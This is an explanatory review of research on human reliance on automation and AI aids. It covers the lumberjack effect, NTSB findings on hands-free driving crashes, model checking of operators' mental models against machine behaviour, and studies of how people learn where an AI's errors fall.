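In engineering, the *degree of automation* is higher when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One would expect the benefits to grow with the degree of automation, but researchers disagree about whether the trouble caused by a machine's failure grows too.

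Several early studies suggested that relying on an aid can do more harm when the aid takes over more of the decision. Sarter and Schroeder, as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, studied pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified the kind of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, both improved the pilots' decisions when the aid was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but wrong information did more damage when it came with a recommendation. Endsley and Kiris found that people took longer to make decisions by hand after using an automated planning aid, and that the effect was greatest for those who had only needed to approve the machine's plan.

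Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier version of the space-capsule task. Their most automated aid repaired the fault unless the operator vetoed the repair. People who had used this aid had spent more time checking its diagnoses, and they coped better when all automation stopped. However, the aid always waited for a fixed period before acting, so its users could not save time by approving quickly and may have checked more simply because they had to wait.

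In Manzey's first experiment, people whose aid carried out the repairs got slightly worse at controlling the oxygen by hand between the first block and the last, while the others improved with practice. The people with the repairing aid were also more likely to skip the test interventions that the hardest faults required, but they followed the wrong diagnosis no more often than anyone else. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is weak evidence that the degree of automation does not affect how often people follow a wrong diagnosis.

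Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. This harm seemed most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. Researchers nicknamed the trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it among professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant and reported that they did not find it. In the title of their 2020 reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged the "absence" of an effect but denied that the study was a "proper test" of the lumberjack effect.

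Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from people with a few hours' training on simplified tasks, and professionals with years of experience may have other ways of noticing trouble. But a study cannot show how a machine's failures affect people if those failures do not test the operator. For a designer, the safest reading of the evidence is that a machine that chooses the action needs stronger protection against its own errors than one that only reports what it has found.

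### Telling people why an aid might be wrong

Telling operators why a machine might fail can make them rely on it more, rather than make them more careful. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look at slides of open country and say whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with advice from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why it might err, the students trusted it and relied on it more, even when the trust was not justified.

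The explanation was that the detector responded to human-like shapes, which shadows and trees can also form. Viewers can understand a mistake from this, but they cannot predict which slides will cause one unless they can already tell a soldier from a shadow. The students had at first expected a nearly perfect machine, so each error shocked them, and knowing the reason made the errors seem normal. That helps if people are rejecting a detector that does better than they do, but if the detector is poor, it replaces healthy suspicion with general reassurance. A warning about failures that is meant to lower trust in some cases can therefore raise it in every case.

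### Drivers who look at the road and do not act

Many cars can now steer and control their own speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. These drivers have none of a pilot's training and may drive thousands of miles without seeing a failure.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a closed track. Each driver supervised a highly reliable system for about half an hour while following another car. That car then pulled out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, for which the system did not brake. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. The drivers who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the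 object. The cars and systems tested are now outdated, but the experiments distinguished watching the road from understanding that one has to act.

Carmakers have since introduced systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera monitors their eyes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that involved one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, and killed three people in total. In each crash, a Ford travelling at more than 70 miles per hour at night hit a stationary vehicle, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

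The crash in San Antonio, Texas, is the clearer case because police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. He told them, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford representatives that he might have glanced at the navigation screen but was "definitely paying attention to the road". The car's records showed that he repeatedly looked away from the road and only briefly looked back. The NTSB concluded that the navigation display had probably distracted him, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation.

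The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it is not designed. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here, because the definition does not specify how much monitoring is proper. BlueCruise's own standard was lax, since a brief glance at the road reset the timer for its distraction alert. The Philadelphia driver had received such an alert earlier in her trip after looking away for at least five seconds. If a one-second glance resets the timer, a driver could look away for four seconds in every five without ever triggering the alert. At the San Antonio car's speed, the car would travel about 440 feet in each four-second gap. A driver who went for weeks without an alert might well conclude that this amount of attention was enough.

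In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her view of the road, and the monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. With a clear view, she could have seen the stopped car for about five seconds at her speed of 71 miles per hour, or nearly eight at the posted limit of 45. A vehicle ahead of her, which swerved around the stopped car, shortened that time by an unknown amount. Her Ford's sensors detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact.

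Like the drivers on the test track, the BlueCruise driver was facing the hazard and did nothing, but alcohol and her phone could explain the crash without any false belief about the car. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Investigators could not interview her and did not find out how well she knew BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance from the earlier alert and from the way she seems to have held the phone to avoid another.

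Neither investigation established what the driver thought the car would do about a stationary vehicle. A driver who expected it to stop was probably wrong, because the NTSB found that the Fords' collision warning and automatic braking likely could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Yet the car allowed hands-free driving on those roads at night, and in Philadelphia it did so in a work zone whose reduced speed limit was missing from its map. Newsday reports Ford's position that the system is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. Both statements are true, but a driver could know them and still not know that a stopped car was an especially hard case.

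The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short distractions over time and distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a phone. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that address known limitations and set maximum speeds according to what a system can handle. Limiting BlueCruise to speeds at which it can detect a stationary vehicle would protect drivers whether or not they understood the limitation. Better eye-tracking would have helped most in San Antonio, where the driver was looking away, but it would do little for a driver who sees the hazard and waits for the car to brake.

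Drivers also lack a reliable overall crash figure on which to base their trust. Ford did not learn of the Philadelphia crash until NTSB investigators contacted it a month later, because the data its cars routinely sent back did not directly report airbag deployments. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably undercounts crashes involving such systems.

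## Comparing a model of the machine with a model of the operator

Before a system goes into use, and without interviewing anyone, analysts can look for false expectations like those the two Ford drivers may have had. They write down how the machine behaves and how an operator might reasonably believe it behaves. A computer then searches for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions disagree.

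Analysts usually write each description as a *finite state machine*, a list of states with rules for which event leads from one state to another. *Model checking* automatically searches every state that such a description can reach. It covers all the sequences of events, where a simulator session covers only a few, but it uses a crude model of a person instead of real people.

### A small example

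Imagine a driver-assistance system with four states: off, cruising at a set speed on an open road, following a moving car, and stopped. If the car it is following brakes to a halt, the system stops too. While cruising, it ignores stationary objects, because its designers did not want it to brake for every road sign. The driver's mental model has only three states (off, on and stopped), and the driver believes that whenever the system is on, it will stop for a stationary car.

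| Event | What the machine does | What the driver believes it does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | Off → cruising | Off → on |
| A slower car comes into range | Cruising → following | Stays on |
| That car leaves the lane | Following → cruising | Stays on |
| The car ahead is stationary | Following → stopped; cruising → no change | On → stopped |

The descriptions agree as long as "off" goes with "off", "stopped" with "stopped", and either "cruising" or "following" with "on". To check this, the computer tracks pairs of the machine's state and the driver's belief. It starts from off/off, and pressing the button leads to cruising/on. Meeting a slower car then leads to following/on, and if that car stops, to stopped/stopped, which is safe. But meeting a stationary car while cruising leads to cruising/stopped, in which the driver expects their own car to brake and it does not. The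 search reaches five of the 12 possible pairs, one of which is dangerous.

The result includes the sequence of events that leads to the disagreement between the two models. Here, the driver presses the button and the car then meets a stationary car. In a longer sequence, the driver's car follows another car, which leaves the lane and reveals a stationary car ahead. Victor and colleagues used this longer sequence in their 2018 test-track experiments. A driver who has often seen the system stop behind a moving car has no reason to suspect that it will treat the stationary car differently.

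### A known autopilot surprise

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies the method to a problem researchers had already seen. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which switched on "altitude capture", a function that ends the climb at the selected height.

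Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot changed by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and in doing so switched off altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain increased the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet a minute. That took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing to end the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500.

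Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: which of four modes controlled the climb, and whether altitude capture was on. He left out speeds and exact heights and kept only two events, nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. The pilot's mental model had one variable, whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. In this model, once the pilot switches capture on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot cancels capture. The pilot's belief is correct if it is "yes" exactly when capture is on or the autopilot is levelling off. The search produced the sequence from the simulator in 0.24 seconds.

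Rushby already knew about that surprise, so the attempts to repair it are better evidence for the method. Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same case by hand, proposed leaving capture on until the autopilot entered "altitude hold", the mode that keeps the aircraft at its current height. When Rushby made this change, the search found a new problem. A pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button partway through the climb would now cancel capture without expecting to. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects but had not reported this one.

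Rushby reversed that part of the repair, and the next search exposed another mismatch. The pilot would expect a second press of the capture button to cancel the capture, but if the autopilot had already begun levelling off, it would continue. After one more change, the two descriptions matched in all seven states the system could reach.

He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could become wrong at any moment. This produced many disagreements. He then added a light that showed whether capture was on, and a rule that the pilot checked it before every action. After these changes, no action led to a surprise. An analyst can therefore test whether a display prevents surprises caused by forgetting before anyone builds it. However, the modelled pilot always looks at the light and understands it, unlike some of the pilots in the Boeing 747 eye-tracking study.

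Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and his example was small enough to analyse by hand. His description also allowed the aircraft to reach an altitude before coming near it, which is impossible. Extra sequences like this can cause false alarms in the search, but they cannot hide a real disagreement between the two models.

*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) looked for causes of confusion among drivers. Byrnes and Sturton found 23 transitions for which a specification allowed more than one outcome, all caused by three major ambiguities. Two manufacturers could follow such a specification exactly and build cars that behave differently. Another 52 transitions broke at least one of their rules for showing the driver what state the system is in.

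### When a simpler model is enough

Operators cannot learn every state of a complex machine, and they do not need to. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) explains when a simplified user model and an interface are together enough for a task. The task divides the machine's states into groups that the operator has to distinguish, and differences within a group can stay hidden. The operator must always be able to tell which group the machine is in and predict which group it will enter after the next event.

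A user model can fall short of this standard in three ways. It can put the machine in the wrong group, leave out a change the machine can make, or include a change it will not make.

In the driver-assistance example, the driver has to know whether the car will stop for a stationary car ahead. It does so in only one of the two states "cruising" and "following", so the driver must be able to tell them apart, perhaps with the help of a display. The two states could share the label "on" if the driver only had to know whether the system was controlling the speed. If the designers made the car stop in both states, the driver's three-state model would be correct as it stands.

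This makes Mumaw's call for a "simple but complete" mental model precise. The model can omit anything that makes no difference to the task. Rushby suggests that if even the smallest adequate model of a machine needs many states, the design may be too complex for people to operate reliably. He also proposes writing an instruction manual as a state machine and comparing it with the system it describes.

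### What the displays allow an operator to know

Rushby's method requires guessing what the operator believes. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) starts instead from the most the operator could know. Two situations are indistinguishable if they give the operator the same information. The operator *knows* a fact if it is true in every possible situation indistinguishable from the current one.

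Suppose an aircraft has a single light that is on when the wheels are up. When the light is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, and even a well-trained pilot cannot tell which from the light alone. Similarly, the operator of the leaking tank cannot know about the leak if the screen shows only the level.

This definition overestimates people's reasoning because it assumes they know every logical consequence of what they see. Under it, a chess player would know the result of a game after the first move. Moses and Shamo therefore add a more limited kind of knowledge: what the displays show, what a skilled operator immediately sees from them, and what follows from applying the rules learned in training once. The operator's conclusions can still be false if a display or a rule is wrong.

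They call the operator's knowledge *sound* if everything the operator concludes is true, and *adequate* if the operator also recognises every unacceptable state. They prove that an operator with sound but limited knowledge knows nothing that a perfect reasoner with the same displays would not know. So if a safe and an unsafe state look identical, training cannot make the operator's knowledge adequate, and the displays or the machine must change.

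Moses and Shamo applied this to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine did not register the change.

Moses and Shamo compared two sequences of events. In one, the machine processes the original data and then the correction, and gives the right treatment. In the other, it processes only the original data and gives the wrong treatment. In both cases, the operator sees the corrected values and a signal that the machine is ready. Because the two cases look the same to the operator, Moses and Shamo could prove that no mental model would have been adequate for this design. Their remedy is to have the machine display a not-ready signal after any correction until it has processed the new data. This warns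 the operator before treatment starts, while it is still possible to wait.

This proof applies to every operator, so it is stronger than a finding that one plausible mental model is wrong. But it depends on the analyst's list of possible situations. An analyst who had not thought of very fast corrections could have proved the original design adequate. Moses and Shamo already knew about the fault from the accident investigations, and they assume the operator will notice and understand the new signal.

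Related logics can also represent an operator's false beliefs and ignorance. Wang and Pinto describe one that researchers applied to the crash of Air France flight 447, to illustrate a pilot who does not know the aircraft's state and is unaware of that ignorance. Wang and Pinto found few tools that can check such models automatically.

### NASA's models of the 737 MAX

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and other researchers from NASA and elsewhere use state machines to compare several views of the Boeing 737 MAX. They distinguish the designers' idea of a system, the machine itself, the information its interface provides, and the pilot's understanding. Their main example is a switch under the cockpit floor.

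On the previous generation of the aircraft, the 737NG, this switch stopped the electric trim motor whenever the pilot moved the control column against it, so a pilot could stop nose-down trim by pulling back. MCAS, the software involved in both MAX crashes, had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so the MAX disabled the switch during MCAS's nose-down commands. Pulling back still stopped the motor if the autopilot or the speed trim system was commanding it. A designer who knew which system was commanding the motor could always predict whether pulling back would work, but the pilot could not, because the cockpit did not show which system it was.

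Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, compared machine models of the 737NG and the MAX, using the NG model as a stand-in for what a pilot moving to the MAX would expect. The comparison directly shows the column's changed effect. It also shows an inconsistency, because pushing the column forward still stopped nose-up trim from any source. A display identifying MCAS would make the column's effect predictable, but the design would still be inconsistent.

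They also found that nothing marked the point at which repeated MCAS commands had moved the stabilizer too far for the pilot to hold the nose up by hand.

Barshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did their analysis after the accidents. They knew which part of the aircraft to examine, so their success does not show that analysts would have picked it out of all the MAX's systems during design. But the comparison needed only a description of the old and new trim systems, which Boeing had, and did not require a detailed theory of how pilots think. The state model did not cover how the continuous stall warning affected the crew's fear and memory, which the researchers discuss separately.

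### Learning a model of the driver

Another approach is to learn a model of the person from their behaviour and check whether the automation can keep the situation safe despite what the person does. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, tried this with a car following another on a single-lane road. They simulated the driver in ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception, memory and decision-making that can be run as a program.

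A learning algorithm gave the simulated driver sequences of time gaps to the car ahead, drawn from four possible values, and recorded how it accelerated or braked. From these responses, the algorithm built a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and gap. It then tried random sequences to look for any that made the state machine behave differently from the simulated driver.

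The researchers next treated driving as a game between the automation and everything it could not control, including the driver, the other car and sensor errors. The automation could leave the driver alone, issue a warning or force the car to brake. It wins if the following car stays behind the other one until it reaches its destination. A program found a strategy that guarantees a win within the model, whatever the other players do. At one point in a simulation, the driver chose to accelerate when the measured gap was zero, and the automation braked instead.

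A guarantee like this could protect drivers who don't know the system's limits, because it does not require their beliefs to be correct. But it holds only for people who behave like the learned model, which, unlike real drivers, always responds the same way to the same sequence of gaps. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had planned to run each strategy against the full simulated driver and use any failures to improve the model, but they did not do this in the study, and they did not test the strategy with people.

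### Where the method is weakest

Analysts cannot directly observe an operator's mental model, but they can derive one from a manual, the previous version of a machine, questionnaires or a psychological simulation. Rushby argues that a plausible model is enough, because the aim is to find error-prone designs rather than describe a particular person. This is a good defence when the search finds a disagreement between the operator's model and the machine, but a weaker one when it finds none. For example, a model copied from a correct manual would have contained the autothrottle rule that most of Sarter and Woods's pilots did not understand, so the comparison would have missed the gap in their knowledge.

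Psychological simulations might supply more realistic models, but converting them into a form that a model checker can search still takes a lot of work. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) translated three small simulations by hand, including one of choosing whether to eat or drink. They left out learning and randomness in memory recall, and they did not run a model checker on the translations. A model without these features cannot represent a pilot who learned a rule but fails to recall it, as happened to three of the pilots in the autothrottle test.

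The number of states also grows quickly as settings are added. A machine with 25 independent on/off settings has about 34 million combinations, which is within the range Rushby describes as routine. With 40 settings there are about a trillion, and each may have to be paired with several beliefs. More efficient methods can search many more states than a program that lists them one by one, but analysts still have to simplify. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe formal proofs as applying to "an appropriately scaled model" of a system.

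Simplifying a model can leave out the danger it is meant to find. Rushby could omit exact altitudes because the surprise he modeled depended only on the order of events. A model of the MAX that recorded whether MCAS was active but not how far the stabilizer had moved would have missed the point at which the pilot could no longer hold the nose up. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the exhaustive search with simulation to get the advantages of both.

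Machines that learn from data are even harder to describe. A neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images has no list of modes that analysts could turn into a state machine. They could add a state called "does not recognise the car ahead" and allow it to occur at any time. The search would then show that the car might fail to brake at any time, which is true but does not help a driver decide when to step in. A more useful model would have to describe which images cause the failure, and the designers may not know that.

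*IDDMBSE* (2026), a proposal for engineering autonomous systems, acknowledges that model checking needs simplifications that "quickly lose fidelity" and that testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults. It combines both with monitoring while the system is in use. This monitoring can catch a failure that both missed, if someone has specified what to monitor.

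## How operators learn where a machine fails

Operators can learn where a machine fails by noticing which cases it gets wrong, even when its designers cannot list its failure states. Manufacturers and employers can also teach the failures they have found. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly with students and online workers.

### Learning from the machine's mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game set on a simulated assembly line to study learning by experience. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if he was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing, so a player should accept only if Marvin is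 more than 80% likely to be right.

Bansal and colleagues randomly chose the rule for what counted as defective, so players could not become good at inspecting the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning Marvin's error boundary. For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker accepted a wrong recommendation about a small red circle, then learned to overrule Marvin on those. She kept accepting wrong recommendations about small blue circles, which seem to have surprised her, until she learned to overrule those too. She then made another mistake on a small red circle. After that, she treated all small circles alike and made no more wrong decisions. By then she had wrongly accepted at least five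 recommendations, which cost her as much as 20 correct ones earned. The researchers inferred these stages from her choices.

Her early belief was too narrow. A player can also hold too broad a belief and overrule Marvin on every small object. Each needless overruling costs only the 4 cents the player could have earned, but the player can't detect the mistake from the payments, because overruling pays nothing whether Marvin is right or wrong.

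Players earned more when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as "red and square" or "small and circle". Their earnings generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because more features mean more patterns that could explain any one mistake. With the same number of visible features, players did better when a single combination had an extra condition, which made the errors more specific. A longer description is therefore not always harder to learn, and separate groups of errors seem to cause more trouble than one narrowly defined group.

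Players' learning also depended on how consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern. In two versions, Marvin erred only in cases that fitted the pattern, but got 15% or 30% of those cases right. Players still improved, and by the end all of them were choosing the better action. In another version, Marvin was wrong in 85% of the cases that fitted the pattern and in 15% of those that did not. Players hardly improved in that version, and only about half chose the better action even late in the game.

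In that last version, Marvin was right only 85% of the time outside the pattern, just above the 80% threshold. Accepting its answer there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors outside the pattern. A player who pressed the button every time lost little, so the result may partly reflect a weak incentive to learn.

Bansal and colleagues point out that errors following a strict rule can still look random to an operator if the machine uses information the operator cannot see. They recommend that developers choose the model with more consistent errors when two are equally accurate, and consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can learn. They also suggest a scratchpad that records the errors seen so far, which might let people cope with a more complicated error boundary.

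These results probably overstate how well people learn. To exclude careless workers, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players in each version, but some of these players may have tried and failed to find the pattern. The players were also laypeople who received feedback after every decision. A doctor who uses an AI to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days has to wait up to 30 days to find out whether the prediction was right. If the doctor puts the patient on a special outpatient programme and the patient stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

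Rare failures are even harder to learn this way. If an operator needs to see a failure five times to recognise its pattern, and it happens once in 1,000 decisions, learning the pattern will take 5,000 decisions on average, and a pilot might not survive the first failure.

Seven years after the assembly-line experiments, the conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors. The advice to prefer simple and consistent errors is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from a game about coloured shapes.

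### When an update moves the errors

An operator's knowledge of a machine's error boundary can suddenly become outdated when the maker changes the software. Suppose Marvin's first version is wrong about all 20 small circles in every 100 objects, and an experienced player overrules it on exactly those. Either of two possible updates would halve the number of errors.

| Version | Objects Marvin gets right | Earnings if the player keeps the old habit | Earnings once the player knows the new boundary |
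|---|---|---|---|
| Original: wrong about 20 small circles | 80 | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| Update A: wrong about 10 small blue circles | 90 | 320 cents | 360 cents |
| Update B: wrong about 10 large squares | 90 | 120 cents | 360 cents |

After update B, the experienced player keeps overruling Marvin about small circles, which it now gets right, and accepts its mistakes about large squares. The player's earnings fall from 320 cents to 120, even though Marvin has become more accurate. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn 200 cents, more than the experienced player, because the experienced player is acting on outdated knowledge of Marvin's mistakes.

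Bansal and colleagues found the same effect with real people. In a companion experiment described in *Beyond Accuracy*, updating to a more accurate AI could make the team perform worse if the new errors conflicted with what people had learned. The researchers measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Of the 80 cases the old version got right, Update A gets all 80 right, for a compatibility of 100%, while Update B gets 70 right, for 87.5%.

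Ordinary training gives no extra penalty for new errors, which are mistakes on cases that the old version of a model got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested updates in three high-stakes fields and found that current learning algorithms did not produce compatible ones. They proposed adding such a penalty. Training normally minimises a measure of the model's mistakes, called the loss, L. With the penalty, it minimises L + λD, where D measures only the new errors and λ sets how heavily they count.

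Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, explain that a larger λ will probably make the update more compatible but less accurate, because it forces the new model to make predictions similar to the old one's. They give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to assess skin moles, mainly on the face. New errors about moles elsewhere on the body would seldom mislead this doctor, so a penalty that treats all new errors alike could reduce accuracy with very little benefit.

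The penalty also helps only if operators have learned which answers to trust, because someone who accepts every answer needs only the most accurate version. It doesn't help with cases that the new version has started to get right, which an experienced operator may keep overruling for months.

Aircraft updates can cause the same problem, as happened when the effect of the control column changed on the Boeing 737 MAX. If a maker cannot avoid changing where a machine fails, it could at least describe the change to operators before they use the new version.

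### Meeting failures in training

Trainers can stage a failure where it does no harm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised the simulated space capsule that Manzey's group also used in its later experiments. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do.

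The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid gave half of the students no alarm for two faults, and the researchers made sure these students learned of both. For the other half, the aid detected all ten training faults. In both groups, every diagnosis the aid gave during training was correct.

The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

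| | Met missing alarms in training | Only warned that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

A warning alone helped students very little the first time an alarm failed to sound. The warned group then learned almost as much from that one real failure as the others had learned from training. Training was useful because it let students experience a failure before one could have serious consequences.

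However, the training did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Students in both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed before accepting a diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed the wrong one, with almost no difference between the groups. They had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but did not conclude that it could also misdiagnose one.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite result. During training, its participants were exposed to wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function of the machine.

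They see a good side to this narrow effect because it shows that people can distrust one function of a machine without distrusting the rest. Lee and See wanted trust to be specific in this way. But Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust could spread from one function to another, so people may not always separate functions.

The experiment was small, and the percentages for the first missing alarm represent two of 11 students and eight of 10. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the result does not show how long the benefit lasts. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to think it could last, since an early failure had a lasting effect on how thoroughly participants checked diagnoses. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) adds that a second failure reduced those participants' trust less than the first had.

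Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They wrote that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The training results fit this if "prevented" means eliminated, because two of the 11 students who had met missing alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. But a fall from 80% to 18% is worthwhile, and the review's conclusion would mislead a manager who took it as a reason not to stage failures.

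### What drivers hear before they start

Most drivers get no training with a new driver-assistance system, so they first learn about its limits from a manual, a salesperson or an advertisement. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, but according to *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), many users have only a rudimentary mental model of the system and trust it too much.

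Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, examined how much the first description of a system matters. Three groups of 17 people drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, according to Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. All used an identical system, but one group read an accurate description of it, another an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third a description that warned of extra problems that never occurred.

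A questionnaire recorded what the drivers believed about the system. The drivers also did a secondary visual task while driving. If they did less of this task as a difficult situation developed, Beggiato took this as a sign that they expected trouble.

Drivers given an accurate description of the system cut back on the side task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Those given an idealised description did so only after they had encountered the problem once. That first encounter is harmless in a simulator but could cause a crash on a motorway.

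The descriptions also affected drivers' trust. Trust rose steadily among drivers with the accurate description, even though they met the same failures as everyone else. It started lower among those who had read about extra problems but then rose in the same way. Among drivers with the idealised description, trust fell over the six weeks and did not recover. A carmaker that hides limitations to avoid putting customers off may therefore gain their trust only briefly.

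Over the three drives, the beliefs of all three groups moved towards those of the accurately informed group, partly because drivers forgot about problems they had not met. In the simulator, forgetting was harmless because those problems did not exist. But Beggiato also saw drivers forget on real roads, in a study where 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times within two months. They learned most on the first drive, and their trust and skill levelled off after the fifth, or about three and a half hours of driving. They tended to forget real limitations that they had read about but not experienced.

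Ten drives without a failure are almost no evidence that a rare failure does not exist. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that a failure occurs once in 1,000 drives or never. After ten drives without it, the chance that it exists has fallen only from 50% to 49.7%, and after 100 drives to 47.5%. Drivers who have stopped thinking about the failure by then have forgotten it, since their drives gave them little reason to rule it out. Beggiato recommends periodically reminding drivers of the car's limitations on its display.

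Reminders could help drivers remember where the system fails, but drivers would still have to apply that knowledge. Some of Victor and colleagues' drivers failed to do so on the test track despite explicit instructions. Beggiato's drivers read about particular problems, and their reduced attention to the side task shows that they were ready for trouble, but it doesn't show that they would have braked in time.

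### Describing an AI's weak spots

Developers often know that an AI performs badly on certain kinds of cases but cannot easily fix it. Retraining may need data that is expensive to collect, and fixing one weakness can create another. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) proposed telling users about such weaknesses in the meantime. Their *behaviour descriptions* are short statements of how an AI behaves on a group of cases, for example that it often labels mountain climbing as skiing.

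The researchers tested the idea with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI's answers, and 25 had the same answers plus descriptions of two weak spots. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right in 19 of the 20 ordinary cases each person saw, but in only three of the ten cases from the weak spots. Participants who used the AI were told it was 90% accurate, although it was right in only 73% of the cases they saw.

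One of the AI's weaknesses in identifying birds was that it often confused two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they followed its mistakes. Those who also read about this confusion did as well as people working alone. This is the study's clearest case of a description stopping people from relying on a machine where it fails.

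For hotel reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve answers on the kinds of review the AI often got wrong. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review could only be genuine or fake, always giving the opposite answer to the AI's would have been right for the other four. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong. Telling people that a machine fails is less useful if they cannot work out a better answer, and a percentage may not be enough for them to do so.

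The descriptions did not significantly change overall accuracy on satellite images. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time and could spot most of the AI's mistakes without the descriptions.

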